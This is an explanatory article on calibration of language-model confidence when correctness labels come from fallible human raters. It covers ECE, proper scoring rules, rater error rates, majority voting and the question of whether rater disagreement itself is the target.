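# What calibration means when the training labels are human judgments of correctness

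## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about 70% of them. For a language model, the event is usually that its answer is correct, and its confidence is the probability it gives to that event. If the model's confidence is calibrated, a doctor who reads an answer marked 95% knows there is roughly a 5% chance that it is wrong.

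Checking whether a model's confidence is calibrated requires deciding which of its answers were correct. People often make that judgment, and they make mistakes. A model's confidence can therefore be perfectly calibrated to their judgments and still overstate how often its answers are true.

### Ten answers worked by hand

Let Z be the confidence and Y the truth: 1 if the answer is in fact correct, 0 if it is not. Confidence is calibrated to truth if, among answers with confidence z, a share z is correct, whatever z is:

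P(Y = 1 | Z = z) = z

The table lists ten invented answers. The last column, A, records the verdict of a rater, a person who judges whether an answer is correct. A is 1 if the rater accepted the answer and 0 if the rater rejected it.

| Answer | Confidence Z | Truth Y | Verdict A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
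| 6 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

No two of these answers have the same confidence, so the definition cannot be applied directly. Researchers instead sort answers into confidence bands. Splitting the table at 0.6 gives two bands. Answers 1 to 5 have a mean confidence of 0.80 and three of the five are correct, a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy. Answers 6 to 10 have a mean confidence of 0.40 and two of the five are correct, so there is no gap.

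A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. If the model's confidence is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The upper band's point, at (0.80, 0.60), lies below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident in that band.

The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It weights each band's gap by the share of answers in that band and adds them up:

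ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |share correct − mean confidence|

The table gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10 against truth, but this number depends on the bands. Five equal bands between 0 and 1 give 0.16 for the same ten answers if each band includes its upper edge, and 0.17 if it includes its lower edge. Ten answers are far too few for any of these figures to mean much, but the choice of bands also affects the result on real data. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists this dependence among the main limits of ECE for language models, and adds that evaluators rarely justify the bands they choose.

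### A calibrated forecast can be useless

Half of the ten answers are correct. A model that gave each answer a confidence of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero against truth, but its confidence would not help anyone find the wrong answers. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a similar example with pictures of animals: if seven in ten are cats, a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero.

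So calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is right half the time can be perfectly calibrated. It also differs from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of that ability is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The constant forecast scores 0.5, no better than chance. In the table, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 18 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. The table's model is therefore more useful than the constant forecast to anyone with time to double-check only a few answers, even though its ECE is worse.

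### Why scoring on a label teaches the frequency of that label

Suppose a label L comes out 1 with probability p, and a forecaster gives the probability q. The Brier score charges the squared error, (q − L)². Its average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term is zero only when q = p, so the best policy is to report the true frequency.

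Log loss is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. If the label is 1 with probability p, the slope of the average loss is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which again is zero only at q = p. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the full proof. Scores whose average is best only at q = p are called strictly proper scoring rules, and many reasonable-looking scores don't qualify. For example, the average of the distance |q − L| between the forecast and the label is p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q. When p = 0.7, this average is lowest at q = 1, so a model trained to minimize it would learn to overstate its confidence.

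The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. On the ten answers, always giving 0.5 yields a Brier score of 0.25, while the table's confidences yield 0.235, even though their ECE is higher.

The algebra is the same whether L records rain, a coin toss or a rater's verdict. If a model minimises either loss on raters' verdicts, its confidence therefore moves towards the rate at which raters accept answers, even if the answers are true at a different rate.

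This holds at the minimum, which training may not reach. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a model too simple for its data can miss it even with unlimited examples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a different obstacle in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and a reward strengthens the better ones. The reward was Y − (Z − Y)², which is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Their explanation is that the training learns only from confidence values the model happens to produce, and before training fewer than 5% of its responses had confidence below 0.5.

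### Where the confidence and the labels come from

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer. This works tolerably well when the answer is a single letter on a multiple-choice test. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with free text: the probability of one correct idea is split among its many phrasings, and a long answer looks improbable merely because it is long.

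The common alternative is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. This doesn't require token probabilities, which commercial services often hide. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models through such services and got usable token probabilities from none of them.

Kapoor and colleagues preferred to train a separate output. They had models answer questions, labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and trained the model further to predict that label from the question and the answer. About a thousand labelled answers were enough to beat methods that needed no such training. This approach depends on the labels most plainly of the three, because the output learns to predict them.

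For many tasks, the labels come from an answer key or from a program that runs the model's code against tests. Where neither exists, people judge the answers. Using an answer key can also involve human judgment. Kapoor and colleagues used a strong language model to decide whether a free-text answer matched the key, after comparing its decisions with those of human graders. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has a key written and reviewed by experts for 2,500 very hard questions, and its organisers still had to pay the public to find errors in it.

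Even when a computer checks a proof, people must judge whether it answers the intended question. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to work on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and verified its results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two of the verified results relied on the written questions having left out conditions. They were correct for the questions as written but useless for the intended ones, and the researchers removed both from the main count.

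In medicine, the label is often a specialist's reading of an image, and specialists disagree. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that standard calibration methods assume clean labels and can produce misleading confidence when the labels are noisy.

### How well calibrated are current models?

Calibration depends heavily on the model and the test. Khaitan and colleagues asked for a probability of success before each attempt, so they measured the model's forecast of solving the problem, not its confidence in a finished answer. On the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, the mean forecast was 0.617, but the model solved only nine (0.103). The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. The model solved two of the 42 problems with forecasts in the 0.50s and three of the eight with forecasts in the 0.80s. The forecasts were far too high, but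 they helped somewhat to distinguish the problems the model solved from those it didn't (AUROC 0.714).

On Humanity's Last Exam, models have improved but remain well off. When the exam came out, calibration errors exceeded 80 percentage points. Among the dozen most accurate entries on the current leaderboard they run from 20 to 57, with one figure missing. (The exam uses a root-mean-square version of the error, so these are not directly comparable with an ECE.)

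Results are more mixed on easier material. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests how well models read changes in land from satellite images. On its questions that require a map, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.91 confidence but was right 66.1% of the time. GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.77 and was right 80.4% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly underconfident, averaging 0.63 and being right 78.8% of the time. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a similar split between companies. In the top confidence band, OpenAI's model averaged about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's was close to calibrated on the plain version of the test.

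Some of this spread probably comes from differences in test difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models and found that, like people, they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, so a test chosen because models fail it will tend to show overconfidence.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on four-choice questions, where guessing at random with confidence 0.25 earns a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models scored worse than that, including several with reasonable accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' technical reports for nine recent model families.

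### Truth, one rater's verdict and a panel's vote

Ibrahim and Zaki obtained a much lower error. The best calibrated of their 19 language models, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had a median ECE of 0.066 across 15 tasks, such as recognising misinformation or politeness. The labels were human judgments, merged into one label per item. They note that they measured calibration to those labels and not to the underlying qualities, on which trained people disagree.

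In the table of ten answers, the model is calibrated to raters, meaning that among answers with confidence z they accept a share z, but it is overconfident about the truth in its upper band. Using the same confidences and the same two bands, raters accepted four of the five answers with mean confidence 0.80 and two of the five with mean confidence 0.40, so the ECE against their verdicts is zero.

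Two rates describe the raters' mistakes. The false-acceptance rate, a, is the probability that a rater accepts an incorrect answer, P(A = 1 | Y = 0). In the table, raters accept two of the five incorrect answers (3 and 8), so a = 0.4. The true-acceptance rate, b, is the probability that a rater accepts a correct answer, P(A = 1 | Y = 1). Raters accept four of the five correct answers, so b = 0.8. A perfect rater has a = 0 and b = 1. In the lower band, raters wrongly accept answer 8 and wrongly reject answer 9, so the number of accepted answers still equals the number of correct ones.

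Suppose the same two rates apply to a large batch of answers, half of them correct, and a model cannot tell the answers apart. Its confidence in each answer should be 0.50 if it is calibrated to truth, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 if it is calibrated to one rater's verdict.

Many datasets keep neither and instead record the majority vote of a panel. If three raters vote and their mistakes are unrelated, the panel accepts 89.6% of correct answers and 35.2% of incorrect ones, so the calibrated confidence is 0.624. The panel errs on 22.8% of answers, compared with 30% for a single rater, but its acceptance rate is further from the true share of correct answers. Voting removes nearly half of the wrongful rejections but only about an eighth of the wrongful acceptances, so fewer of the wrongful acceptances are offset by wrongful rejections.

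Pavlovic describes a variant that keeps the split of the votes instead of the winner, which may suit questions with no single right answer. In this batch the average split is 0.60, the same as the single rater's figure. A model that gave the same confidence every time, whether 0.50, 0.60 or 0.624, would pass a calibration test if it were scored against the matching labels.

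## What does confidence track after training on human verdicts?

How far a model's confidence ends up from the truth after training on verdicts depends on the raters' two rates, a and b.

Let x stand for everything the model can use about a question and its answer, and let p, the true chance, be P(Y = 1 | x). A rater can accept the answer in two ways. Either it is correct (probability p) and the rater accepts it (probability b), or it is incorrect (probability 1 − p) and the rater accepts it anyway (probability a). Adding the two gives

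P(A = 1 | x) = bp + a(1 − p) = a + (b − a)p

This assumes class-conditional error, meaning that a and b depend only on whether the answer is correct. With a strictly proper loss and enough verdicts, a flexible model learns this acceptance rate instead of the true chance, as Olmin and Lindsten (2021) point out in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*.

### A worked example

Suppose raters accept 20% of incorrect answers and 90% of correct ones, so a = 0.20 and b = 0.90. The line is then 0.20 + 0.70p.

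| True chance p | Confidence after training | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | +0.17 |
| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.865 | −0.085 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Confidence stays between 0.20 and 0.90. An answer that is certainly wrong gets 0.20 because raters accept a fifth of such answers. Confidence equals the true probability of being correct, p, when p = a/(a + b), which is 0.20/0.30, or 0.667. The model is underconfident when p is higher than this and overconfident when it is lower.

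The crossing would move with different raters. If they never accepted an incorrect answer (a = 0), confidence would be too low wherever the probability of being correct is above zero. Confidence would be too high wherever that probability is below one if they never rejected a correct answer (b = 1).

Suppose that half the answers in a batch have a 0.95 chance of being correct and half have a 0.10 chance. Raters accept 86.5% of the first half and 27% of the second, which matches the model's confidence, so the ECE against verdicts is 0. Against truth it is 0.5 × 0.085 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.1275. Most of this error cancels out in the batch averages, where mean confidence is 0.5675 and the share of correct answers is 0.525.

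If a model already gave the true chances, 0.95 and 0.10, its Brier score on the verdicts would be higher than that of a model matching the verdict rates, by 0.5 × 0.085² + 0.5 × 0.17², or about 0.018. Further training on these verdicts would therefore worsen its calibration to truth.

### More verdicts leave the gap

At the lower level, the observed acceptance rate varies around 0.27, with a standard error of about 0.044 for 100 answers and about 0.0004 for a million. The true chance that an answer is correct is 0.10 in both cases, so collecting more answers makes the acceptance rate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.10.

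Hanada and Futami (2026) prove a more general result in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*. It covers any fixed rule that turns a panel's verdicts into one number, such as an average or a majority vote. With class-conditional error, the expected value of that number is again a straight-line function of the true chance that the answer is correct. It equals the true chance everywhere only if the rule averages 0 on incorrect answers and 1 on correct ones. No vote or average of verdicts does that if the panel sometimes gets answers wrong.

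They also tested recalibration, which adjusts the confidences of a finished model to fit new labels. On four public datasets, they simulated raters with fixed error rates and applied three recalibration methods to the average verdict. The ECE against the original labels got worse in 11 of the 12 combinations. For the mortgage dataset HMDA, it rose from 0.064 to 0.153 in the worst case.

The next experiment used labels from real people, whose error rates may well vary from item to item. The task was to tell animals from vehicles in small photographs, each labelled by three people. Recalibrating to their average response cut the ECE against those responses from 0.028 to below 0.005, but increased the ECE against the dataset's reference labels.

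### Accuracy can survive when calibration does not

Olmin and Lindsten trained a small network on a two-class toy problem after flipping each label with probability 0.2. The flipped labels barely reduced its accuracy on clean test points, which was 98.4% compared with 99.2% for a network trained on clean labels, but they made its probabilities clearly less certain.

The reason is that these errors were symmetric. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the learned confidence is 0.2 + 0.6p, which exceeds one half exactly when the true chance p does. Decisions made at a cutoff of one half therefore stay the same, but those at other cutoffs change. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) give the shift in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. If labels flip with probability f, a cutoff of t on the true chance becomes t + f(1 − 2t) on the learned confidence. With f = 0.2, someone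 who wants answers with a true chance above 0.9 should set the cutoff at 0.74. A cutoff of 0.9 would select nothing, because this model's confidence never exceeds 0.8.

With the raters in the worked example, even the cutoff of one half moves, because a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to only a 0.43 chance that the answer is correct.

Some losses keep the same minimum when label errors are symmetric. One is the distance |q − L| between forecast and label, but it pushes every forecast to 0 or 1, so the probabilities are lost. Olmin and Lindsten prove that losses robust in this sense are never strictly proper, so changing the loss doesn't restore calibration.

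### One verdict, a share of raters or a majority

A developer with several verdicts per answer can train on a single verdict, on the share of raters who accepted the answer, or on the majority vote. If all the raters have the same two error rates, the first two targets lead to the same confidence, though the share varies less from answer to answer.

A majority vote changes the error rates. If raters' verdicts are independent given whether the answer is correct, a panel of three wrongly accepts an answer with probability 3a²(1 − a) + a³, the chance that at least two members accept it. This is lower than a single rater's rate by a(1 − a)(1 − 2a), which is positive only if a is below one half. Likewise, b rises only if it is already above one half. If each rater accepts 60% of incorrect answers, a panel of three accepts 64.8%.

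The raters in the worked example meet both conditions. For the same batch, voting gives:

| Raters voting | Panel's a | Panel's b | Confidence at p = 0.95 | Confidence at p = 0.10 | ECE against truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0.270 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.972 | 0.929 | 0.191 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.991 | 0.945 | 0.151 | 0.028 |
| 11 | 0.012 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.110 | 0.005 |

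Adding independent raters eventually removes the distortion if each rater is better than a coin toss on both correct and incorrect answers. It can take many raters, though, because calibration depends on the balance between the two kinds of error as well as their size. For example, when the true chance of being correct is 0.667, a single rater's wrongful acceptances and rejections cancel, but a panel of three raises confidence to 0.683.

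The earlier batch with a = 0.4 and b = 0.8 is a worse case. A panel of three moves confidence further from the truth than a single rater does, and a panel of five moves it further still, to 0.630. The smallest odd-sized panel that brings confidence closer to the truth than a single rater does has 17 members.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) seem to find the opposite in *How many labelers do you have?* In their main model, training on every individual label gives calibrated probabilities and training on the majority vote does not. But their target is the probability that an individual rater gives a label, and they assume that raters respond independently to a given item. If each rater has a 70% chance of accepting an answer, a majority of three accepts it 78.4% of the time and a majority of nine about 90%. Majority voting exaggerates the raters' leaning, and they show that this exaggeration, measured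 in log-odds, grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters.

The two results differ in why raters disagree. If raters make independent errors on a matter of fact, about 90% of a large panel will accept a correct answer and about 20% will accept an incorrect one, so the majority vote identifies the correct answers. If a particular answer would split any panel 70 to 30, adding raters confirms the split but gives no new evidence about whether the answer is true.

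### When the error rates depend on the answer

Raters may be more easily fooled by some answers than by others. Error of this kind is called item-dependent, and it turns a and b into functions of x. Menon and colleagues prove the general formula, which in the present notation is

P(A = 1 | x) = a(x) + (b(x) − a(x))p(x)

If raters accept some type of answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, then a(x) = b(x), and the chance that they accept it does not depend on the chance that it is right. Verdicts on such answers therefore give no information about whether the answers are right, no matter how many we collect.

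If a and b are constant and b exceeds a, training on verdicts preserves the ranking of answers. The acceptance rates of two answers differ by (b − a) times the difference in their true chances, so the gaps shrink but the order stays the same. In the worked example, the verdict-trained model therefore has the same AUROC against truth, 0.93, as a model that gives the true chances. (Scored against verdicts, both would appear to have an AUROC of only 0.80, because some verdicts are wrong.) The model's confidence is therefore just as useful as the true chances for deciding which answers to double-check first, but reading 0.27 as the probability that an answer is correct would be badly misleading.

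When rater error varies by item, confidence can also rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose a plainly written answer has a 0.60 chance of being correct, and raters accept such answers at the rates in the worked example, 20% when wrong and 90% when right. Its acceptance rate is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.62. A polished answer has a 0.40 chance of being correct, but raters accept 70% of polished answers when they are wrong and 95% when they are right, so its acceptance rate is 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.80. The model learns to be more confident in the polished answer, which is less likely to be correct, and the model's ECE against verdicts can still be zero. These rates are invented, and how people actually err would have to be measured.

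Menon and colleagues give conditions under which the ranking survives. For every answer, b(x) must exceed a(x). The error rates may vary between answers only through a score that ranks the answers in the same order as their true chances, which rules out errors that depend on polish, as in the example. Neither kind of error may become more common as the true chance moves from one half towards zero or one. Finally, the wrongful-rejection rate minus the wrongful-acceptance rate must not increase as the true chance rises.

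Suppose raters struggle only with borderline cases. They give the wrong verdict 5% of the time when an answer's true chance of being correct is 0.10 or 0.90, 20% of the time when it is 0.70, and 35% of the time when it is 0.50. They then accept answers with true chances of 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 at rates of 0.14, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.86. These rates rank the answers correctly, but only the rate at 0.50 matches the true chance.

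Menon and colleagues construct a case that fails without the last condition. In a numerical version of that case, raters never reject a correct answer, and they accept an incorrect one 40% of the time if its true chance of being correct was at most one half and never otherwise. An answer with a true chance of 0.45 then has an acceptance rate of 0.67, and one with a true chance of 0.55 has an acceptance rate of 0.55.

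The order matters partly because distorted probabilities are much easier to correct when they still rank cases correctly. In *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use distorted probabilities to estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. If the probabilities are in the right order, the estimate converges to the right value after isotonic calibration, which fits a never-decreasing curve from probabilities to labels. The labels have to record the truth, however, because the same curve fitted to human verdicts would only reproduce the acceptance rates.

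### How far apart can the two errors be?

The ECE against verdicts and the ECE against truth, computed on the same answers with the same bands, differ by at most the fraction of answers on which the verdict is wrong. This bound holds for any pattern of rater error, including item-dependent error and mistakes that all the raters share.

The proof takes three steps. In any one band, switching from verdicts to truth changes the observed frequency but leaves the mean confidence alone, so the gap between them changes by at most |share accepted − share correct|. That difference is at most the share of the band's answers with a wrong verdict, because each wrong verdict shifts the count by one. Weighting the bands by their size and adding them up gives

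|ECE against verdicts − ECE against truth| ≤ P(A ≠ Y)

In the worked example, 47.5% of answers are incorrect, and raters accept a fifth of them. The other 52.5% are correct, and raters reject a tenth of them. The verdict is wrong on 9.5% + 5.25% = 14.75% of answers. The two ECEs differ by 0.1275, slightly less than the limit, because wrongful acceptances and rejections partly cancel within each half of the batch. If b were 1, nothing would cancel, verdicts would be wrong on 9.5% of answers, and the ECE against truth would be exactly 0.095.

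The bound is useful when raters make few mistakes. If a model has an ECE of 0.03 against verdicts and at most 5% of the verdicts are wrong, its ECE against truth is at most 0.08. With the 22.8% error rate from the earlier panel of three, the limit rises to 0.258, which is too loose to be useful. The bound also applies only to the average over all answers. If 2% of answers have confidence above 0.95, raters could wrongly accept every one of them and the overall rate of wrong verdicts could still be only 2%. Using the bound also requires knowing how often the verdicts are wrong.

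### One-sided errors can reverse a comparison

Developers use correctness labels both to train methods of producing confidence and to choose between them. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that faulty labels can reverse the choice. The faulty labels in their study came from exact match, a program that accepts an answer only if its wording matches a reference answer. They treated human judgments as the truth.

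Two language models answered 300 factual questions and gave a confidence for each answer. Using exact-match labels on some of the questions, the researchers fitted several replacements for the models' raw confidence and kept the one with the best Brier score for each combination of model and question set. This was a rescaled confidence in four of the six combinations and a constant in the other two. They then froze these choices and had people judge both models' answers to 90 held-out questions. Of these 180 answers, the judges found 115 correct and 26 incorrect, and nearly all the rest were refusals.

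On the 141 judged answers, the chosen methods beat raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored against exact match. Scored against the human labels, they were worse than raw confidence by 0.103 points (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166), even though the answers and confidences were the same. They were also worse when scored against either of the two main judges alone (by 0.114 and 0.130 points).

Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and all 26 wrong ones, so a = 0 and b = 0.58 in the notation used here. The models were right on 82% of these answers, but exact match marked only 48% as correct. As a result, well-founded confidence looked like gross overconfidence, and methods that lowered it looked like improvements.

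The algebra behind the reversal is short. Suppose two methods give an answer confidences q₁ and q₂. The difference between their Brier charges is (q₁ − L)² − (q₂ − L)², and replacing the truth Y with a faulty label s changes that difference by

−2(q₁ − q₂)(s − Y)

Feng and colleagues give the example of a correct answer that exact match marked wrong. Raw confidence was 1.00 and rescaled confidence was 0.72. The rescaled method scores worse by 0.28², or about 0.08, against the truth, but better by 0.48 against the faulty label. The formula gives this change as −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56. A label error doesn't affect the comparison if both methods gave the answer the same confidence. When all the errors are of this kind, each one favours whichever method was less confident in that answer, and the effects add up.

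If a system showed users only answers with confidence of at least 0.8, using the chosen methods instead of raw confidence would withhold 57.4 more correct answers per 100, but only 7.8 more wrong ones.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its mechanism. The reversal was clear in one small study, but the researchers did not confirm it when they repeated the study with 255 new questions. Exact match again favoured the rescaled confidence, but the disadvantage under human labels was only 0.017, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060, which includes zero.

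*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of marking error in a smaller audit. In one case, exact match rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell". In another, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was right. Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by three to four points and substantially improved the models' apparent calibration.

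Wrongful acceptances shift the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose an answer is incorrect, and one method gives it a confidence of 0.9 while another gives it 0.5. Scored against the truth, the first method has a squared error of 0.81 and the second 0.25. If a rater accepts the answer, scoring against that verdict lowers the first method's error to 0.01 and leaves the second's at 0.25, so the overconfident method scores better.

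## When is agreement among raters itself the right target?

The error rates a and b only make sense if an answer is in fact correct or incorrect. If three of ten people reject 408 as the value of 17 × 24, they have made a mistake, and a good model should be nearly certain of the answer regardless of the vote. But if three of ten people don't find a joke funny, nobody is wrong. The 70–30 split is then most of what there is to know, and a model should predict it.

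*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) also uses jokes as an example of a subjective question. Its example of an objective question is whether a patient has a tumour. Radiologists disagree about scans, but the tumour is either there or not, and a biopsy or surgery eventually shows which.

Some questions could be treated either as having a right answer or as a matter of degree. Suppose 60% of raters call a post "dehumanizing". If a platform thinks its policy settles what counts as dehumanizing, it must conclude that some raters misapplied the policy. If it treats the policy as loose guidance, it can call this post somewhat dehumanizing, and call another post very dehumanizing if 90% of raters give it that label.

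It is also hard to say whether agreement is the right target when raters judge whether one sentence implies another. The ChaosNLI dataset has 100 people's judgments on each of several thousand sentence pairs. In one pair, a child kicks a football towards the goal, and raters decide whether it follows that a player is passing the ball. The answer depends on what one counts as a pass. Thirty-six raters said it was definitely correct, 31 said definitely incorrect and 33 said neither.

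### The case for predicting the split

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that on questions like this one, a model should predict how people's judgments divide. In the paper's thought experiment, a perfect predictor gives the exact shares of the 100 votes for every pair. Its top choice always matches the majority label, so its accuracy on that label is 100%. But its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagreed, so it looks badly underconfident on the usual test. On part of ChaosNLI, its ECE against the majority label was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the task.

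If 60 of 100 people choose a label, the majority certainly chose it, and a randomly picked person has a 60% chance of having chosen it. Someone who wants to know how people will read a sentence needs that 60%, but ECE against the majority label only checks confidence against the majority's choice.

Baan and colleagues also want to check calibration item by item. If raters accept one answer 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, a model that gives both a confidence of 0.60 is calibrated to raters on average but off by 0.30 on each answer. Their strictest measure detects this. For each item, it adds up the absolute differences between the model's probability for each label and the share of raters who chose it, then halves the total.

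Calibration against the majority label can improve much more than the match between a model's probabilities and the share of raters who chose each label. Baan and colleagues adjusted RoBERTa with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority label fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the raters' shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

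In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to a system that declines to answer when the model's probabilities are far from an estimate of how a crowd would vote. On sentence pairs, the system beat existing methods for deciding when to abstain, and it was competitive with them on hate speech.

### Why majority votes hide disagreement

Developers usually fit the temperature to majority votes. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show why this understates disagreement. Suppose 70% of people choose the first of two labels on a certain kind of item, and a model gives that label a probability of 0.90. A temperature of about 2.6 would lower the 0.90 to 0.70. But the majority vote is the first label on every such item, so the log loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gives that label. This loss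 keeps falling as q rises towards 1, so these items lower the fitted temperature and make the model more certain.

When the temperature is fitted to majority votes, items where the model agrees with the majority lower it and items where the model disagrees raise it. The fitted temperature is still too low if the model was already more confident on the disputed items than the raters' split justifies. For one image model, fitting to majority votes gave a temperature of 2.03, and fitting to the raters' full split gave 3.18.

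In a toy problem with three clusters of points, one of which had labels split 70–30, temperature scaling on majority votes cut the ECE against those votes from 0.033 to 0.011. It also raised the ECE against the labels of randomly drawn raters from 0.063 to 0.096. A developer who had kept only the majority votes would have seen the first change but not the second.

Tao and colleagues then tested two models on each of four datasets. CIFAR-10H contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST contain images of skin lesions. The table gives the ECE against randomly drawn raters for one model per dataset.

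| Dataset | Raters per item | Temperature fitted to majority votes | Temperature fitted to softened majority votes | Flexible method fitted to full split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | about 51 people | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| ChaosNLI | 100 people | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| ISIC 2019 | 9 simulated | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.084 |
| DermaMNIST | 5 simulated | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.039 |

The remedies change the labels used to adjust the model's probabilities, not the model itself. In the last column's method, each label's adjusted score can depend on the scores of all the labels. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, this method cut the ECE by 55–87% relative to ordinary temperature scaling. The same kind of adjustment fitted to majority votes did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight combinations, so the added flexibility does not explain the improvement.

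One randomly chosen rater's label per item was enough to fit the temperature. The resulting ECE was within 0.6 percentage points of the ECE from the full split in every combination. This is consistent with the earlier result that a single verdict and the share of raters lead to the same confidence.

Softened votes can be made without any record of disagreement. The method takes the model's average doubt about the majority label, say 20%, spreads that much probability evenly over all the labels, and fits the temperature to the result. It cut the ECE by 9–77%. The range is wide because the method uses the model's doubt in place of the raters', so it helps only as far as the two match. The 9% cut was for a second model on ISIC 2019, where the method made the model much less certain than the raters' split justified.

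### Can everyone be wrong?

Tao and colleagues use "true label" for a label drawn at random from the raters, so their "true-label" ECE measures calibration against raters' judgments. But a blurry photograph of a cat or a dog still has a correct label, even when raters disagree about which animal it shows.

The difference is clearer with the skin images. Because ISIC 2019 has no public record of several doctors' diagnoses for each image, Tao and colleagues simulated dermatologists who give the consensus diagnosis with a fixed probability, which is 73% for melanoma. If the consensus is right, their disagreements with it are class-conditional errors of the kind described earlier. A model that identified every melanoma with full confidence would then count as overconfident by 0.27, though a patient would surely prefer it to a model with a confidence of 0.73.

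An image of a skin lesion may not contain enough information to tell whether it is a melanoma. The model's confidence should then match the share of similar-looking lesions that biopsies find to be melanomas, which could be well above or below the share of dermatologists who call the lesion a melanoma.

The main objection to making the split among raters the target for every question is that raters as a group can then never be mistaken. Baan and colleagues limit their claim to questions with inherent disagreement, and they call separating it from noise an important challenge. One of their own examples shows how hard this is. A woman "crafts a design on a loom", and raters decide whether it follows that she is sewing. Thirty-five said definitely correct, 34 definitely incorrect and 31 neither. People weave on looms, and weaving isn't sewing, so some of this split may come from raters not knowing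 what a loom is for. The instructions also warned raters that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them, which makes little sense if the questions have no right answers.

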